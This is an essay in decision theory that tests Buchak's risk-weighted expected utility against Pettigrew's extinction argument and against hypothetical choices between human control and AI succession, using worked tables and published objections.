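Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000. With r(x) = x², the long shot on its own is worth only 0.01 lives. Now suppose the rest of the world's value, measured in lives, follows a double exponential distribution. Its probability density peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 2,000 lives in either direction. The table shows how much each option raises the chance that the world's total value reaches various levels.

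| Level of total value | Saving one life for certain | 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −5,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 25 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 92 in 100,000 |

One extra life helps the world reach a given level only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life, which is unlikely. Saving 10,000 lives helps in far more cases, enough to make up for the small chance of success. The long shot therefore gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level, including those not in the table.

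The distribution needs heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values must not fall too quickly. With a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, the certain life would give a better chance of reaching any total value more than about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. Neither option would then dominate, though a moderately cautious person might still choose the long shot.

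But for any fixed amount of background uncertainty, an option can't dominate if its advantage depends on extreme outcomes that are improbable enough. In the example, the long shot stops dominating if its chance of success falls below roughly 1 in 2,000, even if it would save a trillion lives. REU can then still favour saving one life for certain.

### Do the conditions hold for succession?

Tarsney assumes that total value is the sum of what the choice affects and what it doesn't. Total utilitarians accept this, but a conservative who wants to preserve humanity in particular may not care what happens in other galaxies.

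The uncertainty also has to be large enough. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that it is for many altruistic choices. Nobody knows even roughly how many animals have lived on Earth or whether their lives were good, and he thinks this uncertainty amounts to at least billions of human lives. For a donor who could save one life for about $3,500, he thinks reducing existential risk would probably dominate, although his estimates of how much the money could reduce the risk fall on both sides of the threshold.

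A choice about succession has much higher stakes. The population of Pettigrew's flourishing future is tens of millions of times larger than the few billion lives' worth of uncertainty about Earth's past, so uncertainty about ancient fish does little to mask a risk of misery on that scale. Background uncertainty would undo his argument only if there were a substantial chance that other civilisations exist with comparable amounts of happiness or misery.

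Even if such civilisations exist, their fate must be independent of ours, and that may be the hardest condition to meet. If digital minds can suffer here, they can presumably suffer elsewhere, and if competition or tyranny tends to make advanced civilisations miserable, it could do so everywhere. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two-planet example, both civilisations were bound to turn out the same way, and the cautious chooser wanted to end both. If their fates were independent, leaving them alone would be worth 13.6 to her instead of −4, while ending only our own would still be worth −2, so she would want humanity to continue.

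How cautious we should be about succession could therefore depend on whether distant civilisations resemble ours. It seems strange that we would need to know this first. A chooser could avoid the problem by counting only the value that her choice affects. But then she would sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option, as the difference-making chooser did with the coin. She also could no longer say that her caution was about how good the world will be.

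## Is it rational to weight outcomes by their rank?

The argument so far has assumed Buchak's rule. The rule allows the common Allais choices because it violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of rational choice in 1954. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same outcome in some states of the world, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them.

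Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival country's AI project will determine the long-run future, in which case our choice makes no difference. Otherwise, human control leads to a future worth 10, and succession is equally likely to lead to a future worth 30 or 0. The table shows how a chooser with r(x) = x² values the two options for different values of the rival's future.

| Value of the rival's future | Human control | AI succession |
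|---|---|---|
| −100 | −72.5 | −73.1 |
| −50 | −35.0 | −35.6 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 257.5 | 259.4 |

Under expected utility, succession beats human control by 2.5 in every row. Under REU, the chooser prefers human control if the rival would bring disaster and succession if the rival would bring something wonderful, even though she can't affect what the rival does.

REU satisfies a weaker version of the principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "comonotonic" sure-thing principle. It applies only when the states have the same order from worst to best under every option being compared. Changing the rival's future from −100 to −50 leaves it last, so the gap between the options stays the same. This is why a shared suffering tail cancelled in the earlier comparisons. Moving the rival's future from last place to first would change the weights of all the other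 outcomes.

A critic could call this inconsistent, since the part of the gamble that the chooser controls is the same in every row. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, answers that part of a gamble has no fixed value apart from the whole, because the value of the whole depends on features such as its minimum. Insisting that the parts have fixed values assumes the principle in dispute. This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, but the table still looks just as odd.

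### Can expected utility theory describe the same preferences?

In 2015, Pettigrew argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, but that REU maximisers already do so if we describe their outcomes in enough detail. Each outcome becomes a pair of what happens and the gamble it came from. Its new value is its old value multiplied by its decision weight and divided by its probability.

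For example, succession with a 5 per cent suffering tail was worth 12.7 with r(x) = x². The suffering-filled future has a weight of 0.0975 and a probability of 0.05, so its value is multiplied by 1.95, from −100 to −195. The empty future stays at 0, the modest one rises from 10 to 11 and the flourishing one falls from 100 to 45. The ordinary expected utility of these new values is also 12.7.

Buchak doubted that anyone could do this consistently without allowing so many redescriptions that almost any choice would count as rational. She accepts that Pettigrew found a consistent method, but objects that the new values don't reflect anything the chooser cares about. If we add 100 to all the original values, which should make no difference, the new ones become 0, 160, 121 and 90, and the empty future now ranks above the flourishing one.

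Who is right makes little difference to the extinction argument. If the redescription works, the cautious philanthropist's preferences are unchanged and still rational, so she still gives to the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew's other argument from 2015 would rule out her preferences. It treats the value of a gamble as an estimate of what the gamble will be worth. In Buchak's illustration, a bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing, and not betting pays 50. Expected utility values all three options at 50, while a chooser with r(x) = x² values each bet at 25. Her squared errors across the three options total 6,250 however the coin lands, against 5,000 for expected utility. Buchak replies that the chooser has no reason to treat all errors alike, because being right about bad outcomes matters more to her, and that a decision rule has to rank options, not predict their results.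 She concedes that REU maximisers can't describe themselves as aiming at accurate estimates in the ordinary sense. That is a loss, though perhaps a small one for someone who only wants to know what to do.

### Breaking a decision into parts

Briggs's objection is more practical. People simplify hard decisions by dividing them into cases, valuing each case and combining the results, but this often fails under REU.

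Suppose there is an even chance that AI successors would be conscious, and that succession is worth 12.7 if they are and 0 if they aren't. Expected utility would let us average these values. For a chooser with r(x) = x², succession is worth only 0.7 when she works through all the outcomes, and she can't calculate this from 12.7 and 0 alone. Treating the first case as a half chance of 12.7 would give her 3.2.

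Buchak points out that some divisions do work. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the chooser can work out separately what the cursed and uncursed cases contribute. She can't do this for yogurt with and without a topping, because those outcomes overlap in rank. Buchak suggests this is sensible, since the curse is what one should worry about.

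In decisions about succession, though, the natural questions often leave both good and bad futures open, whatever the answer. Different experts can study whether the successors are conscious, whether alignment works and whether one country dominates, but an REU maximiser can't ask each expert for one number and combine them.

### Will the chooser stick to her plans?

Cautious choosers can also foresee abandoning their own plans. In the earlier example of ten years of tests, the chooser preferred a permanent ban on a handover, worth 10, to testing. Briggs's version of the problem adds a small reward for accepting the information, so suppose the tests also produced medical discoveries that added 1 to the value of every outcome. Testing and then keeping human control whatever the results would be worth 11. The chooser could carry out that plan, but she expects that she would hand control to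 AI after a favourable result, so she chooses the ban and gets 10.

Buchak's reply depends on what a chooser is. If a person is a series of selves who each decide for themselves, nobody ever has the option worth 11, because today's self can't make tomorrow's choice. The selves are like two people who each act sensibly and reach a result that both regret. If a person is a single agent over time, she should pick the best plan and carry it out, which gets her the 11. Buchak admits that REU theorists can't combine choosing as a series of selves with the view that rationality applies to a whole life. A government that lasts for decades looks more like a series of selves, so it would lose the medical discoveries even if all its members were rational.

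The philosopher James Joyce raises a related problem about bets. His character Jacob has r(x) = x² and values each dollar equally. One bookmaker sells, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another will buy the same bet for 50 cents. Considering each offer separately, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and sell it for no less than 51, so he refuses both and misses a certain gain of 40 cents. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should consider them together and will then accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he has made no mistake by his own standards.

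This reply works for Jacob, but it requires more of REU maximisers than of other people. If each government agency assessed the risks of its own AI policy, the government would be in Jacob's position unless somebody assessed all the policies together.

### When every prize is a gamble

Someone who wins a million dollars might still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit, so even the certain million in the Allais choices is a gamble over how the rest of life goes. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced the fixed values of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million dollars with bell curves centred on those values, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(x) = x², the certain million is now worth 0.887 and the gamble on five million 0.900, so the chooser takes the gamble. She still prefers the chance of five million in the other pair, so she now makes the same choices as an expected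 utility maximiser.

More caution doesn't help, because they found no exponent that produces both common preferences at this standard deviation. At 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and about 2.9 produce both, but a person would then have to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million would turn out better than the life they had expected without it. At 0.19, only exponents somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6 work, which can hardly explain such a common pattern.

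Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* offers two answers. The first is that the bell curves are the wrong shape. Having a million dollars makes very bad lives less likely without making life predictable, so the curve for winning a million should have a long tail on the bad side, and the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the good side. With these shapes, and if five million is worth only 1.3 times as much as one million, r(x) = x² produces the common choices at standard deviations up to about 0.17. The second answer is that people take thought experiments at face value. They imagine that the million is a sure thing, and REU correctly describes how to reason sensibly about sure things.

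Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, raise technical and philosophical problems with both answers. The second answer seems stronger, but it depends on people's reasons, and there is little evidence about those. Buchak cites a study of 38 people choosing between health outcomes, 14 of whom had Allais preferences. Only seven explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit rank-based weighting, two gave reasons that suggest a shifting idea of what counts as a loss, and three gave a mix of both. Even if the answer succeeds, it defends REU only for choices in which somebody has stipulated the outcomes, and nobody can stipulate that human control will lead to a future worth exactly 10.

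### Splitting the four futures

The labels "modest" and "flourishing" each cover many different futures, so the same objection applies to every four-future model, including the comparisons here. In Thoma and Weisberg's example, r(x) = x² and three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 have an REU of 5/9. Merging the lower two outcomes and giving the merged outcome its own risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the REU to 4/9.

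In the earlier comparison, only AI succession had a suffering tail. We can test that comparison by splitting the modest future into two equally likely outcomes whose values still average 10. The expected utilities stay at 35 for human control and 42 for succession.

| Modest future | Human control | AI succession |
|---|---|---|
| Always worth 10 | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Half worth 20, half worth 0 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
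| Half worth 30, half worth −10 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Half worth 60, half worth −40 | 4.3 | 9.3 |

The chooser switches to succession once the worse half falls below about −5. Human control had looked safe because it would probably lead to a modest future, which the model assigned a guaranteed value of 10. If some comfortable-looking civilisations are slightly worse than nothing, perhaps because of how they treat animals, the same cautious person favours succession.

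Pettigrew's extinction model holds up better. The next table splits his modest and flourishing futures while leaving expected utility almost unchanged. The middle column shows the effect, in millions of units, of lowering the extinction risk when r(x) = x¹·⁵.

| Version of the model | Effect | Exponent above which raising extinction risk wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original four futures | −8.9 | 1.41 |
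| Modest future split evenly between 1.1 × 10¹² and −0.9 × 10¹² | −9.4 | 1.41 |
| Flourishing future a tenth as likely and ten times as good | −12.1 | 1.34 |
| 1% chances of 10¹⁴ and −10¹⁴ taken from the modest future | −22.4 | 1.35 |

The last row adds futures in which ten billion people flourish, or suffer, for ten thousand years instead of a billion years. None of these splits puts survival ahead, and two of them noticeably strengthen the case for extinction. But a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10¹⁵, with no matching chance of misery, would put survival ahead by 6.3 million units. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends on having no fairly likely futures between the modest one and one a hundred million times as good, not on using too few futures.

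### Other ways to be cautious

Someone can reject both expected utility and REU. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that REU violates a compelling principle called Betweenness, which requires a person who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to choosing between them at random. With r(x) = x², Sheila the birdwatcher values 25 species for certain as much as an even chance of 100 or none. Yet she would value a coin toss between these two options at only 18.75 species. It is hard to see why the toss should be worse for her when she is indifferent between its results.

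They also object that REU and expected utility treat risk the same way whether a person is gambling with loose change or with millions. Pettigrew uses Sheila's birds to show that an exponent of 1.5 is moderate and then applies it to 10¹⁹ years of happiness. If attitudes to risk can properly vary with the stakes, the bird example is much weaker evidence that 1.5 is moderate when extinction is at stake.

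Williamson and Bottomley favour weighted-linear utility. Tuthill and Frechette (2002) discuss weighted utility alongside rank-dependent theories as another way of explaining Allais's puzzle. Each outcome has a weight, w, that depends on what the outcome is and not on its rank. An option's value is then a weighted average:

Value = Σ(p × w × u) / Σ(p × w)

A cautious person gives larger weights to worse outcomes. In Pettigrew's model, extinction has a value close to zero, so lowering the extinction risk is better whenever the weighted average of the surviving futures is above about zero. The flourishing future adds 10¹⁴ × w(flourishing) to the numerator of that average, and the suffering-filled future subtracts 10¹² × w(suffering). Even ignoring the modest future, hastening extinction is better only if the suffering-filled future has more than 100 times the weight of the flourishing one.

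That is an extreme attitude. A person who held it would choose an empty future over a gamble between flourishing and misery unless the chance of flourishing was above 99 per cent. An REU maximiser at the threshold for favouring extinction would accept the same gamble at 61 per cent. The difference arises because weighted-linear utility doesn't shrink the weight of flourishing further when flourishing is unlikely.

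Suppose the weights are 3 for the suffering-filled future, 1 for the empty one, 0.9 for the modest one and ⅓ for the flourishing one. With these weights for 0 and 100 species, Sheila would value her gamble at 25 birds, as she does with r(x) = x². In Pettigrew's model the weights favour survival, because misery has only nine times the weight of flourishing. In the three original comparisons between human control and succession, they give the same order as REU:

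| Comparison | Human control | AI succession |
|---|---|---|
| Tail under AI only | 19.3 | 2.3 |
| Equal tails | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Larger tails | −16.3 | −28.8 |

The earlier result that a shared suffering tail always cancels does not carry over, because the denominator can differ between the options. When the tail doesn't cancel, how bad the misery is could affect the choice.

Allais proposed adjusting expected utility for the spread and skewness of the outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Sheila would choose the 49 certain species at any multiple above 0.02, but in Pettigrew's model 0.006 is enough to favour extinction. This doesn't support his conclusion, because the threshold is about the same when misery is impossible. In that case survival can only be better than extinction or equally good, and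 the rule favours extinction only because the chance of a wonderful future increases the spread. A rule that considers only the worst possible outcome can't rank the philanthropist's three options, since all of them leave some chance of misery.

Among these rules, moderate caution leads to the extinction result only if the rule heavily discounts small chances of something very good or penalises good surprises. So risk aversion in general does not imply the result.

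### What should give way?

If hastening extinction is wrong, at least one of Pettigrew's assumptions is false, and the natural candidates are REU and the total view of value. Replacing REU with the weighted-linear rule removes the conclusion without making Sheila any less cautious, and so does keeping REU but limiting how good or bad a future can be. If the best and worst futures were each a twentieth as extreme as Pettigrew supposes, no exponent within Buchak's rough limit would favour extinction. We therefore can't tell from the result alone which assumption is false.

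The total view also causes problems under other decision rules. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism use expected value and are therefore "reckless" about creating good lives, which means they favor tiny chances of enormous populations. They call theories that avoid this "timid" and argue that such theories usually require implausibly extreme risk aversion and can make a choice depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Anyone who adds up happiness without limit must accept one of these problems, which is a reason to doubt that happiness should be added up this way.

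Giving up the total view doesn't guarantee a better answer, because views that give priority to suffering, or that count barely good lives as a loss, can make the case for extinction stronger. The limit just described also wouldn't remove expected utility's own uncomfortable result. Lowering the extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 would still be worth about 51 million years of extraordinary happiness, over 7,000 times as much as saving a hundred children.

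One could instead deny that consequences alone determine what we should do. Pettigrew considers a duty to past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue. He interprets their wishes, like those of people alive today, as wishes for a good future, so the duty doesn't forbid ending humanity to avoid universal misery. That might be right if misery were certain, but it is hard to believe that people who fought and saved for their descendants would have wanted humanity to end because of a 1 in 10 million chance of it.

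The extinction result counts somewhat against REU, but the rule's other problems seem more serious. The most serious is that its recommendation about succession can change when someone describes the modest future in more detail. A person who gave up REU for these reasons could still be cautious about succession, since the weighted-linear chooser also preferred human control when only the AI-led future had a suffering tail.
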